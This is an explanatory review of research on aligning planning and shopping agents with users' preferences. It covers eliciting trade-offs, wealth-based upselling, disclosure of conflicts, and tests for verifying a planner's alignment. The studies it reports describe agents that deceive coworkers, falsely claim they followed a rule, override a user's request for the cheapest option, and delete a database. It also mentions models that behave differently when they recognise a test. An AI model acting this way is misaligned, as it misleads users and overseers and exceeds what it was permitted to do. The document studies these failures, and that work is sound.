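None of the 14 agents that Zhang and colleagues tested closed the gap by finding the trade-off themselves. Each agent combined a language model with software that lets it use tools. It had 10 units of feedback and used one each time it asked a question or showed the user a plan. No agent's revised travel specifications admitted more than 32% of the acceptable plans, whereas the request with the correct trade-off admitted 54%. These percentages weight clearly good plans more heavily than borderline ones. About three quarters of the agents' actions were either asking questions or checking plans without involving the user, and only a tenth were showing her a plan.

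Showing plans is an established method in recommender systems. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011), argue that a search tool should ask questions in a complete and realistic context. It can show examples and invite criticism, such as "I like this but cheaper". Some tools just adjust the current example in response. Others, including theirs, add each criticism to a model of the user's preferences, which helps when preferences conflict. (Planners can also show alternatives to explain a finished plan, but here the aim is to correct the request before planning starts.)

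Zhang and colleagues compared ways of using feedback by giving one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, four sets of instructions for the travel cases. In the table, recall is the share of acceptable plans that the specification admits, and precision is the share of admitted plans that are acceptable. The combined score is high only when both are high. Each figure is an average over the 88 cases.

| Specification | Combined score | Precision | Recall | Cases with an acceptable plan |
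|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.7 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Revised after questions only | 5.3 | 14.7 | 9.6 | 22% |
| Revised without consulting the user | 3.5 | 6.9 | 22.9 | 19% |
| Revised after showing single plans | 15.0 | 14.2 | 43.6 | 35% |
| Revised after showing pairs of plans | 12.3 | 14.6 | 28.6 | 26% |
| Original request with the correct trade-off | 21.5 | 26.5 | 53.8 | 55% |

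Showing single plans that the request ruled out gave a combined score of 15.0, compared with 5.3 for asking questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Gemini, the scores were 13.8 and 2.6.

One of the cases shows how a truthful answer can mislead an agent. Two people want to travel from Newark to Savannah for three days. The request is for a trip within a budget of $1,400, with lodging rated at least 3.0 and restaurants that list no more than two cuisines on average. Only 3 of the 23 restaurants list so few. The simulated user cares little about the number of cuisines and a lot about the price of meals, which the request doesn't mention. About 52,000 plans are acceptable to her, but only 7 of them satisfy the request.

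The agent that could only ask questions asked about cuisines, and the user replied that she generally preferred fewer. Her answer was true but left out that she would accept more cuisines for cheaper meals. After ten questions, the agent had not changed the request. The agent that showed single plans offered her one whose restaurants listed three cuisines on average. She accepted it, and the agent relaxed the limit. Its final specification allowed about 47,000 plans, of which 41% were acceptable. The planner then found a plan that she accepted even though it was 8% over budget.

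But the agent in the experiment could ask only which direction the user preferred for one attribute, or how important that attribute was. It could not ask whether she would accept more cuisines in return for cheaper meals, which might have revealed the trade-off at once. The agents that could choose between asking and showing had the same restriction. So the experiment shows that seeing plans works better than questions about one attribute at a time, but not whether it also works better than good questions about trade-offs.

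Showing plans also didn't lead to acceptable plans more often than letting the same model work freely. The planner succeeded in 35% of cases after single plans were shown, and in 31% to 36% when Gemini 3.6 Flash chose its own approach. Showing plans raised recall from 14–18 to 43.6 but lowered precision from 19–26 to 14.2. The extra acceptable plans came with many unacceptable ones, and the planner delivers only one plan. The combined score overstates the benefit of showing plans here, although it usually predicts the planner's success. When the planner succeeded with only one of two specifications for the same case, that specification had the higher score 87% of the time.

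A single judgement from the user doubled the planner's success rate, and improvement stopped after about four units of feedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents should first show plans outside the request, to find out what the request wrongly excludes, and then use the remaining feedback to rule out plans the user would reject.

An agent could be more selective by finding the trade-off the user would accept instead of relaxing each condition. The agent that showed pairs of plans was meant to do this. Both plans in a pair broke the same condition, but only one offered something in return. If the user accepted only that one, the agent could add the trade-off to the specification. It ended with a meaningful trade-off in 28 of the 88 cases. In those cases its combined score was 20.1, not far below the 23.7 for the correct trade-off, so the main difficulty was guessing which trade-off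 to test. In the Savannah case, it tested whether better-rated restaurants would make up for more cuisines, but the user cared much more about cheap meals.

Real requests may also be harder to revise than these. Each case contained only one planned trade-off, within one category such as restaurants, whereas a real traveller might also accept a worse hotel for a better flight. Zhang and colleagues judged each specification on the same options the agent had seen, so a rule that happened to separate good plans from bad ones in Savannah would score well even if it failed in another city.

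### Plans that look good and plans that help

Users may also prefer plans that do not help them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Planorama, a website where 126 people answered 300 maths and trivia questions. For each question, language models wrote two plans, each a set of step-by-step instructions for the user. Users first chose the plan they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random. Balepur and colleagues measured each plan's helpfulness by whether users' first answers were correct and how quickly they reached them, adjusting for differences in skill.

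The plan most users preferred was the more helpful one in 52% of maths questions and 56% of trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Users were about as accurate and fast with the plans they had personally rejected as with the ones they had chosen, so differences in what suited each user don't explain the result.

Each plan had only about seven users on average, so the data can't always reliably show which of two plans helped more. This would push the agreement towards 50% even if users were fairly good judges. But it doesn't explain why users did no better with their own choices, since that comparison doesn't require ranking the plans.

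Some flaws appeared only when people tried to follow the plan. One question was which country the sport played by the Auckland Aces comes from. Users preferred a plan that used a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly. In maths, users preferred plans with fewer steps, although the number of steps made no measurable difference to how helpful a plan was.

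The traveller, by contrast, can see what a meal costs before she chooses, and if she cares about the price itself, her reaction is direct evidence of what she wants. Her reaction is much weaker evidence about things she has to predict, such as whether 40 minutes is long enough to change planes. Balepur and colleagues recommend learning from what happens when people use plans, though they acknowledge that this costs more and is difficult where success is subjective. It would work well for a robot that makes deliveries every day but come too late for someone planning a once-in-a-lifetime trip. They also warn that optimising only for helpfulness could be paternalistic, so users' preferences should still count.

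### Preferences formed by the options shown

ReSHAPE is motivated by research on constructed preferences, but its simulated user has fixed preferences from the start. Showing the user plans helps the agent discover these preferences but cannot change them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no way to judge a revision when the user's preferences change during the conversation.

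If the user's preferences depend on which options the agent shows first, the same plan can have several regret values. This is a problem for the definition of misalignment as well as for the experiment.

Suppose the traveller would value a tenth of a rating point at $2 after seeing cheap restaurants first, but at $12 after seeing highly rated ones first. Choosing Y over X saves $42 and gives up four tenths of a point, so she would be $34 better off with Y by the first valuation and $6 better off with X by the second. Unless one order gives a more accurate picture of what she wants, neither X nor Y is clearly a mismatch. But Z is worse than both by either valuation, so an agent that books Z is misaligned.

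The definition can therefore be kept in a weaker form, in which a plan is misaligned if another available plan is better by every valuation the user might reasonably form. This still covers many bad plans, but it gives the agent considerable freedom to influence which valuation the user forms. For example, a booking service that earned a commission from X could show highly rated restaurants first, and the traveller would then sincerely prefer X. Her case is less extreme than Bob's because she had no settled preference, whereas his conversion to conspiracy theories reversed one he already had. The lack of a settled preference also makes the influence on her harder to detect.

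If the traveller's preferences depend on how the options are shown, they can't determine which ways of showing them are reasonable, so someone still has to decide that. The agent can test for this dependence by showing her the same options and figures in a different order. If she chooses Y both times, the agent has good reason to treat that as her preference. If her choice changes, the agent has no stable trade-off to add to the specification and should leave the choice between X and Y to her.

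## Agents that infer what the user wants and do not report the trade-off

An agent that doesn't ask the user about a trade-off still has to make one. A classical planner uses weights that someone wrote down and can change, but a language-model agent has no written weights. Its trade-offs come from its training, its prompt and whatever it reads about the user, such as a stored profile or an inbox. For example, it may recommend paying $60 more for a direct flight without having been told how much the user values the time saved.

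Researchers can estimate an agent's trade-offs from its choices even when the agent doesn't report them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers how much extra a model would pay for a feature. The amounts depended on whether the prompt contained a description of the user, examples, or both, and they could become extreme when the prompt included a hint that the user might prefer expensive options. Under some prompts, models picked options by their position in the list or by a single attribute. A sentence about the user can therefore change an agent's trade-offs as much as an engineer could by editing a weight, even if nobody intends it to.

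Economists study delegation as a principal–agent problem, in which a principal hands a decision to an agent who has different information and may have different aims. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies this view to language models that shop for people. The agent can't observe the user's preferences, so it infers them from the prompt, earlier conversations, past behaviour and demographic data. Its developers' design choices also affect what it does, and may not suit the user. An agent can therefore serve the user badly even if it has no aims of its own. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent only as a function from context to recommendations, and tests whether the recommendations change with the user's wealth.

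### The same request from wealthy and poor users

Priyanshu and colleagues made three fixed lists of 200 options each. The flights from Denver to Chicago cost $91 to $883, and the health insurance plans cost $85 to $1,350 a month. The doctoral programmes in computer science ranged from paying the student $20,000 a year to costing $61,000.

They then invented 32 users, all called Alex, one for each combination of five attributes with two levels each: wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of the 16 wealthy users had a poor counterpart with the same four other attributes.

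All the users made the same requests, such as "Find me a flight". Thirteen models from the GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3.5 families searched the lists and returned five recommendations each time. In the main condition, the agent could look up the user's attributes but didn't have to. Six of the models looked up the user's finances in every run. For eight of the models, the table shows how much more the recommended options cost on average for wealthy users than for poor ones.

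| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | unreliable |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

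Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where their results were reliable. Some Gemini results were unreliable because the models often invented entries that weren't on the list. More capable models were not generally better. Within the GPT-5 family, the price gap between flights recommended to wealthier and poorer users rose from $13 for the smallest model to $107 for the largest. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs but made little use of them when choosing flights.

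The users were either very wealthy or struggling, which probably makes the gaps larger than they would be for people with ordinary incomes. Still, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of wealth in a different experiment, reported in *Just Ask for a Table*. They told a travel assistant that certain airlines sponsored its website, then offered it a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and another at similar times for $500 to $700. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of runs when the user had $500, and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000. Raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points.

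### When a dearer option may suit the user

A user who says only "Find me a flight" leaves the agent to judge how much she values comfort and time, and her wealth may be useful evidence. Suppose one flight costs $120 and takes six hours with a stop, while a direct flight costs $240 and takes three. The direct flight is better for anyone who values an hour at more than $40. Wealthy travellers may be more likely to value their time that highly, so an agent that considers wealth could serve many of them better than one that treats everyone alike.

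It would also make mistakes. A frugal wealthy traveller who values an hour at $10 would have a regret of $90 if the agent booked the direct flight, and a poor traveller who values an hour at $70 because of an urgent meeting would have the same regret if it booked the slower one. The price gaps don't measure how often such mistakes happen, because the invented users had no preferences against which to measure regret. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that wealthier people may want the more expensive options.

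They do find the direction of the changes suspicious. When the request stated no preference about price, agents that knew a user was wealthy recommended options 36 percentile points higher on the price list than agents that knew nothing about the user. Agents that knew a user was poor recommended options only 2 points lower, a difference that could be chance. This looks more like upselling than fitting each recommendation to the user. But if the agents already recommended fairly cheap options when they knew nothing, they had little room to go lower. For doctoral programmes, recommendations changed more for poor users than for wealthy ones.

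Priyanshu and colleagues raise a separate privacy objection, which applies even if the more expensive flight suits the user. Someone who lets an agent read her email may not expect a message about her pension to affect which flights it recommends. They call this use of the message a breach of contextual integrity, the principle that information should be used in ways that fit the setting in which a person shared it.

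### When the user asks for the cheapest

The case is clearer when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. Even an agent that followed the request exactly would average more than $91, the lowest price on the list, because it had to name five flights. But the poor users' results show that the model could find much cheaper flights for the same request.

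When users asked for the cheapest flight, the gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus had the largest average gap for flights across all requests, so most of that average must come from requests that didn't ask for a low price. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap was $208 for the cheapest flight, larger than its average of $177. The evidence that agents override a clear instruction is therefore strong for Gemini and much weaker for the other two.

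A small departure from the instruction could be what the user wants. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight may prefer to pay $20 more to avoid a stop, just as the delivery robot's user asked for speed and then preferred a slightly slower route. An extra $208 is hard to defend in this way. In one run, a user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago, and the agent read three emails about money and recommended a $601 business-class ticket when a $91 ticket was available. An agent that suspects the user would like more comfort can recommend the cheapest flight first and mention the more expensive one as an alternative.

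Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the agent may interpret "cheapest" relative to its estimate of what the user can afford. A numerical limit leaves less room for interpretation. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, although it persisted for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this improvement follows from the limit itself, because the gap can't exceed $109 if every recommendation costs between $91 and $200. A price limit is also only a cut-off, so a $199 flight satisfies it as well as a $91 one.

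### Hiding personal data

Another possible remedy is to keep the agent from seeing the user's finances. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked that attribute, the average gap for flights fell to between −$11 and $17 across the 13 models. Blocking other attributes usually left most of the gap in place and sometimes widened it. When the user's job was hidden, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month. Half of the wealthy users had entry-level or hourly jobs, so hiding the job probably removed a sign that they were less wealthy.

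The first result is weak evidence about real users. Each wealthy user had a poor counterpart who matched on everything else, so an agent that couldn't see their finances couldn't tell them apart, and the gap had to close, apart from random variation. A real person's job and neighbourhood can indicate her wealth. Priyanshu and colleagues warn that agents could use such data to infer what the user has hidden, which is plausible, but this comparison can't test it. Comparing executives with hourly workers after blocking financial data would be a better test.

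Another test removed the profile and left only the inbox. Each user had ten emails, two for each attribute, with the same subject lines for wealthy and poor users. For example, the body of a tax return email mentioned $847,000 in capital gains in one version and $31,400 in wages in the other. When only the subject lines were visible, no model showed a significant gap. With the full inbox, the gap for flights averaged about a third of what it was with the profile.

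Limiting the agent to two emails often widened the gap. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was $248 with two emails and $59 with all ten. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was $175 with two and $91 with all ten. Gemini opened both financial emails first in 97% of the two-email runs, so what it read showed little except that the user was wealthy. Limiting how much an agent reads is therefore a poor safeguard if the agent chooses what to read.

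Personal data can also reach the seller through the agent's behaviour. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), an agent that had a detailed description of its user asked questions and reacted to prices in ways that revealed how much the user would pay. The transcripts still revealed this after the researchers removed personal details from them.

### What agents leave unsaid

Each test in the wealth study ended after one set of recommendations. A real user who saw five expensive flights could ask for a cheaper one, but she may not think to ask if the agent gives no sign that cheaper flights exist. Priyanshu and colleagues found that agents rarely gave any such sign. Even when wealthy users had asked for the cheapest flight, in most replies the agents offered a more expensive itinerary without mentioning a cheaper alternative or what they had inferred about how much the user would pay.

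Some newer models are more open about conflicts. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user. When a user's requirements couldn't all be met, the larger GPT-5.6 and Claude models generally explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Qwen models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. The models differed similarly in whether they stated their assumptions. If a travel plan doesn't say that it assumes the user has a car, someone who relies on public transport could book a room before finding out.

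Asking an agent about its habits isn't a reliable way to check them. Song and colleagues gave 14 of the models a questionnaire, and every answer described the model as typically explaining conflicts and offering alternatives. On the tasks, the models did so in 43% of relevant cases on average.

Agents also often fail to disclose conflicts between instructions. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) tested the open-weight models Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In each of 52 scenarios, a saved note about the user conflicted with the developer's instruction file. For example, the user might forbid database migrations without her approval while the developer's file required an immediate one. The agent did not disclose the conflict in 89% of 1,383 runs. It mentioned it or justified its choice in 5% and stopped to ask in 6%.

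Models differed in which instruction they followed. When the developer's file required an action that the user had forbidden, Llama-3.3-70B took it in 97% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%. The order of the text also affected the choice, as it did for the shopping agents that favoured whichever preference came first. In conflicts about facts or procedures, all three models followed the developer's file more often when it was placed closer to the user's request.

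The figure of 89% probably overstates how often these agents would stay silent in use. Most runs ended in a tool call, such as a command to migrate the database, and 98.8% of those came with no text. Many deployed agents write a message after their tools have run, and they could mention the conflict there. Pandey also identified disclosures by looking for certain words. A disclosure that used different words would count as silence, so the true rate of silence may be lower, although the paper calls its figure a lower bound. The study also didn't include the leading proprietary models.

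A final message isn't always reliable either. After breaking a rule, some agents in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) reported that they had complied with it.

### What users need to know before they decide

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, studied agents that handle returns, cancellations and flight changes. They looked for five kinds of information that such agents may need to give a customer:

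- corrections of a false belief
- the available options
- rules that limit what she can do
- the consequences of a decision
- relevant records that she didn't ask for

In one test, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the system could cancel only whole orders. One agent explained this, and the customer kept the order. In another run, the researchers made the agent write private reasoning before each reply. This time the agent didn't tell the customer about the rule and asked her to confirm the cancellation, which she did.

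Across five models, private reasoning improved results on some kinds of task and worsened them on others. To test whether missing information caused the failures, Li and colleagues paired 214 failed conversations with successful ones on the same tasks. They went back to the customer's last decision before the agent first changed a record, and added information from the successful conversation to the agent's message. The agent's first change was then correct in 12% of the cases where it had been wrong, compared with 6% when the researchers only made the message longer. But the final result was right in 20% of cases with the added information and 19% with the longer message, so other errors remained.

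The missing information was most often a correction or a rule, and least often a list of options. These tasks usually have a right answer, so they are better evidence about mistakes than about preferences. A customer choosing a flight would need a list of options more than the users in these tasks did.

An agent that correctly infers a preference may still sacrifice more to satisfy it than the user would accept. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, simulated a company where personal agents divided up tasks for four employees. Two of the employees had privately told colleagues that they avoided working with Bob, who had harassed them, but one of the two had to work with him. Their agents had only a broad instruction to handle the assignments and another to keep private information private. Of the 140 agents that used open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their user away from Bob,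 and 107 of those gave coworkers false or misleading reasons. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 4 of 20 cases and misled coworkers with true statements in another 11. GPT-5.6 Sol said nothing deceptive in 11 of 20 cases.

An agent in this scenario cannot be honest, keep the secret and get the preferred task all at once, so these rates don't indicate how often agents deceive people in ordinary work. But the scenario does show a trade-off that a user could easily miss. She may be glad to avoid Bob, yet object to her agent lying to her colleagues or promising them favours in her name, which 31 of 180 agents did. Taraz and colleagues note that users have little reason to look into how an agent reached an outcome they like.

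Incident records are unlikely to fill this gap, because a user who pays $200 too much for a flight may never find out and so can't report it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented failures and concluded that what people can notice, stop or undo depends on how much an agent does between points where the user is involved, as well as on the model. One company founder found out only afterwards that a coding agent had deleted a database, but a loss like that does get reported.

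### Prompts that ask for disclosure

Developers can tell an agent to disclose more. Li and colleagues added an instruction to give customers the relevant facts, rules, options and consequences before asking them to decide. When agents had to reason privately first, the instruction raised the success rate from 52.3% to 57.6% for GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Without private reasoning, the gains were 2.8 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.2 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

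Telling the agent which source to obey can make disclosure worse. When Pandey added a rule that the developer's file took absolute precedence, GPT-OSS-20B took actions the user had forbidden in 90% of runs, up from 28% without the rule. It also stopped less often to ask. A developer who adds such a rule to settle minor formatting conflicts might accidentally remove a safeguard.

Users can ask for disclosure themselves. Maier and colleagues had the user ask the travel assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The average rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models, and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. By comparison, an instruction from the website's operator to serve only the customer lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

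The table may not have caused most of the reduction. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table, and telling the assistant not to discuss sponsorship, lowered the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%. But a table also lets a user who isn't sure she wants the cheapest flight compare the options and decide for herself, as do more elaborate displays of the options an agent didn't choose. Maier and colleagues offered only two flights, so the assistant could easily list both. With 200 flights, it would probably have to choose which ones to include, and it could leave out the cheap ones if it had inferred that the user was wealthy.

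## Why watching a planner may not reveal its preferences

Watching an agent that doesn't report its trade-offs may not reveal its preferences, because many different weights can produce the same plan. If the delivery robot's weights on minutes and collisions match the user's, it takes route C whether its weight on a private room is 4, like hers, or 40. She couldn't tell which of these weights it has even if she watched it for a year.

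The difference matters in another building, where two routes have the same risk of collision. One takes 40 minutes and crosses no private rooms, and the other takes 20 minutes and crosses one. The robot with a weight of 40 counts the shorter route as 60 minutes, so it takes the longer one. The user counts the shorter route as 24 minutes, so her regret is 16 minutes. Even this trip shows only that the robot's weight on a room is at least 20, which is consistent with a weight of 21 or 4,000.

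### The weights that fit a plan

Ng and Russell described this ambiguity in 2000, in early research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Brown and colleagues use the term consistent reward set for all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. For route C, the set contains all weights that make C cost no more than A or B. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on minutes, collisions and rooms, the conditions are

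10w₁ ≤ 0.3w₂ + 3w₃ (C is at least as good as A)

5w₁ ≤ 2w₃ (C is at least as good as B)

The left side of each condition is the penalty for C's extra minutes, and the right side is the penalty for the collisions and rooms it avoids. Each condition allows a half-space of weights, meaning all those on one side of a plane through zero. The half-spaces overlap in a wedge that starts at zero and widens without limit, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't affect whether they meet the conditions. With w₁ at 1 and w₂ at 10, the first condition requires a room weight of at least 2.33 and the second at least 2.5.

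For a planner that maximises reward, the general condition is

w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that the policy takes there and every alternative b. Φ(s, a) lists the expected total for each objective if the planner takes action a and then follows its policy.

A planner can meet all these conditions and still be misaligned. Weights of zero on everything always meet them, but a robot with those weights would score driving in circles as highly as any other behavior. A robot whose weights lie on the edge of the wedge also meets them, even though it is indifferent between B and C. Brown and colleagues therefore define a smaller aligned reward set, which contains only the reward functions that give exact alignment. To test for membership, they replace "at least as good" with "strictly better" in each condition, which excludes zero weights and the edges of the wedge.

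The proof that this is sufficient does not cover users who are indifferent between two actions. Suppose a robot can take a direct route in 20 minutes, or drive to the lobby and choose between a route that takes 21 minutes in total and one that takes 17 but crosses a private room. The user considers crossing the room as bad as 4 extra minutes, so she is indifferent between the lobby routes and prefers the direct one. If the tester assumes that she would take the 21-minute route from the lobby, the test only checks that the robot prefers 20 minutes to 21. A robot that treats crossing the room as 1 extra minute passes this test, but then takes the 17-minute route. The tester can prevent this by also checking that the robot prefers the direct route to the 17-minute one.

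### A driving test for planners

Brown and colleagues use these conditions to design a short test that only an aligned planner will pass. They assume that the planner is rational, meaning that it always acts optimally by its own reward function. They also assume that this function is a weighted sum of objectives the planner shares with the user. By their Theorem 1, a tester can then verify exact alignment with any of four kinds of question. In the table, k is the number of objectives and d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

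| What the tester asks for | Questions needed | How the answers help |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 | The tester checks them against the conditions |
| The reward in particular states | At most k | The tester solves equations for the weights |
| The long-term value of states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | Subtracting the value of what follows gives the reward |
| Preferences between pairs of trips | Few, as each random comparison tends to rule out a share of the remaining weights | Each answer gives one half-space |

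A tester who cares about both buildings could ask the delivery robot whether it prefers C to A, C to B, and the 20-minute route to the 40-minute one. If the robot's other weights match the user's, the robot passes only with a room weight between 2.5 and 20. Checking alignment is easier than working out the weights, because the tester doesn't need to know whether the room weight is 4 or 15 when either produces the right choice in both buildings.

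Watching actions can't provide the same certainty. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester knows nothing about how the robot chooses. A robot that takes C on 90% of trips and A on the rest has a 35% chance of taking C on all of ten trips. The chance falls to 0.5% over 50 trips but never reaches zero. The proof depends on the robot behaving randomly. If the tester knows the probability of every action in every state, she can verify alignment in that building, but not in another one.

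Experiments in random grid worlds compared the different kinds of question. Tests based on weights or preferences made no mistakes. The best test using only actions was nearly perfect. It asked the robot what it would do at each step of trips chosen to teach the user's preferences. Another action test, which asked only about the states behind the essential half-space conditions, needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. In one small grid, where the robot had to reach a goal without entering water, two preference questions were enough.

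Real users don't usually know their own reward functions, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from a user's comparisons of pairs of simulated drives. With a simulated user, the best tests were 100% accurate, meaning that they always gave the same result as a list of more than 1,000 comparisons. One of them needed only 6 of the 100 original questions. Brown and colleagues did not measure the regret caused by the cars' driving.

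In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, the test's accuracy peaked at 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers decided which reward functions were truly aligned by watching the planner complete one drive with each and judging whether it seemed reasonable. They acknowledge that this ignores situations the car would rarely reach. Some of the errors may therefore lie in these judgements rather than in the test. Tests built from comparisons can also be too strict, since a car that wrongly ranks two bad drives may still choose the best one.

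### Choosing where to watch

Brown and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to verify, within a tolerance ε, that a robot is aligned in every environment with the same states and rewards, if the tester can design the two. The tester first rescales the rewards so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. In every other state, the robot can stay forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. Staying shows that the robot values its current state at α or more, while gambling shows that it values that state at α or less.

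Suppose the user values a state at 0.6 and the permitted error is 0.05. An aligned robot stays in an environment where α is 0.55 and gambles in one where α is 0.65. Any robot that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester sets up a similar pair of gambles for every state. The permitted error is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor, so that small errors don't add up to more than ε over a long run.

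In the theorem, a complete policy counts as one query. With 1,000 states, the tester would have to check nearly 2,000 decisions and know how much the user values every state. She would also need a world in which the robot can jump from anywhere to the best or worst state, which is practical only in simulation.

A tester who can't build environments can still choose carefully among existing ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for a program that learns an expert's reward function from demonstrations. The program first watches the expert in every available environment, then repeatedly picks the one where it should learn the most about the parts of the reward function it is still unsure of. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. An observer could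 use the same approach on a planner, much as He and Dragan's method picks test environments for a designer.

Villin and colleagues assume that the expert chooses somewhat at random but favours better plans. This randomness can help an observer infer weights that a perfectly consistent planner's choices would not reveal. Suppose the delivery robot takes each route with probability proportional to e^(−cost). With a room weight of 4, it would take C on about 95% of trips, but with a weight of 40 it would practically always take C. But the observer has to know how random the robot's choices are, because a robot that always takes C might have a high room weight or might just choose less randomly.

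### Assumptions about the robot and the user

These methods all assume that the robot is trying to do well by its own reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour reveals nothing about preferences without some assumption of this kind. A robot on route C may share the user's preferences and choose the route it likes best, or it may have exactly the opposite preferences and always choose the route it likes least. Both robots would take the same routes in every building, so watching the robot in more buildings wouldn't help. Preferring the simpler explanation wouldn't help either, because the two are about equally simple.

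Armstrong and Mindermann write about people, whose reasoning nobody can inspect directly. The problem doesn't arise for a classical route planner, because its engineers know that it minimises its cost function.

The assumption of shared objectives can fail even for a simple robot. Suppose the delivery robot also counts battery use, but every test question compares trips that use the same amount of power. The robot could pass the test and then cross private rooms to save power. Brown and colleagues reply that a robot can sometimes detect that its objectives don't explain a person's feedback, and ask what is missing. That would help if the user cared about something the robot didn't count, but here the robot counts something the tester left out. The test also doesn't suit a user whose preferences no set of weights can express, such as the one who judged routes P, Q and R by the worse of two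 problems.

The user must also be able to give the right answers, which is doubtful when people forget objectives that matter to them. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a guarantee that a system will meet new requirements drawn from the same population as those used to develop it. This guarantee doesn't need a single true reward function, but it leaves open whether that population reflects what people actually want.

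### Testing language-model agents

All three assumptions are less likely to hold for language-model agents. Nobody knows which objectives such an agent uses or whether it pursues any consistently, and its user often has not yet worked out her own trade-offs. Researchers have tried several of the test's question types on language models, with mixed results.

The quickest test of a planner's preferences is to ask it for its weights. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights four models stated with their decisions in medical diagnosis tasks. For each patient, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The study also asked each model how likely the illness was, because the same decision implies different weights at different probabilities. If deferring isn't an option, a model that diagnoses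 an illness it considers 20% likely must treat a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. At 50%, it need only treat the two errors as equally bad.

The researchers then fitted the penalties for errors and deferral that best explained each model's decisions. The table shows how many decisions matched the model's stated penalties and how many matched the fitted ones.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs when the prompt gave the true probability |
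|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. But picking one of the three options at random would match 33% of decisions on average, so the costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less well than chance. The fitted costs are also less informative than they look, because in some tasks the models almost always deferred, which many different costs would explain. Giving a model the true probability also changed the costs its decisions implied, so a tester might find different weights depending on how she worded the case. These are all old models, and newer ones may state costs that match their decisions better.

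Preference questions have similar problems. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) found that a minor change in prompt format often reversed a model's choice. Models can still be very consistent when the format is fixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices.

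Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly 51% of the time, about what chance would give. When the prompt just urged the model to do well, its work won 77% of the time. A consistent set of answers therefore doesn't show that a model will work harder for what it says it prefers. It might still follow its ranking when choosing between two flights, which is closer to what a planner does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose a particular trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

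An agent's actions are harder to interpret if it can recognise when it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite number of tests may then fail to distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves differently outside the tests. An environment that offers a gamble in every state would be easy to recognise as a test.

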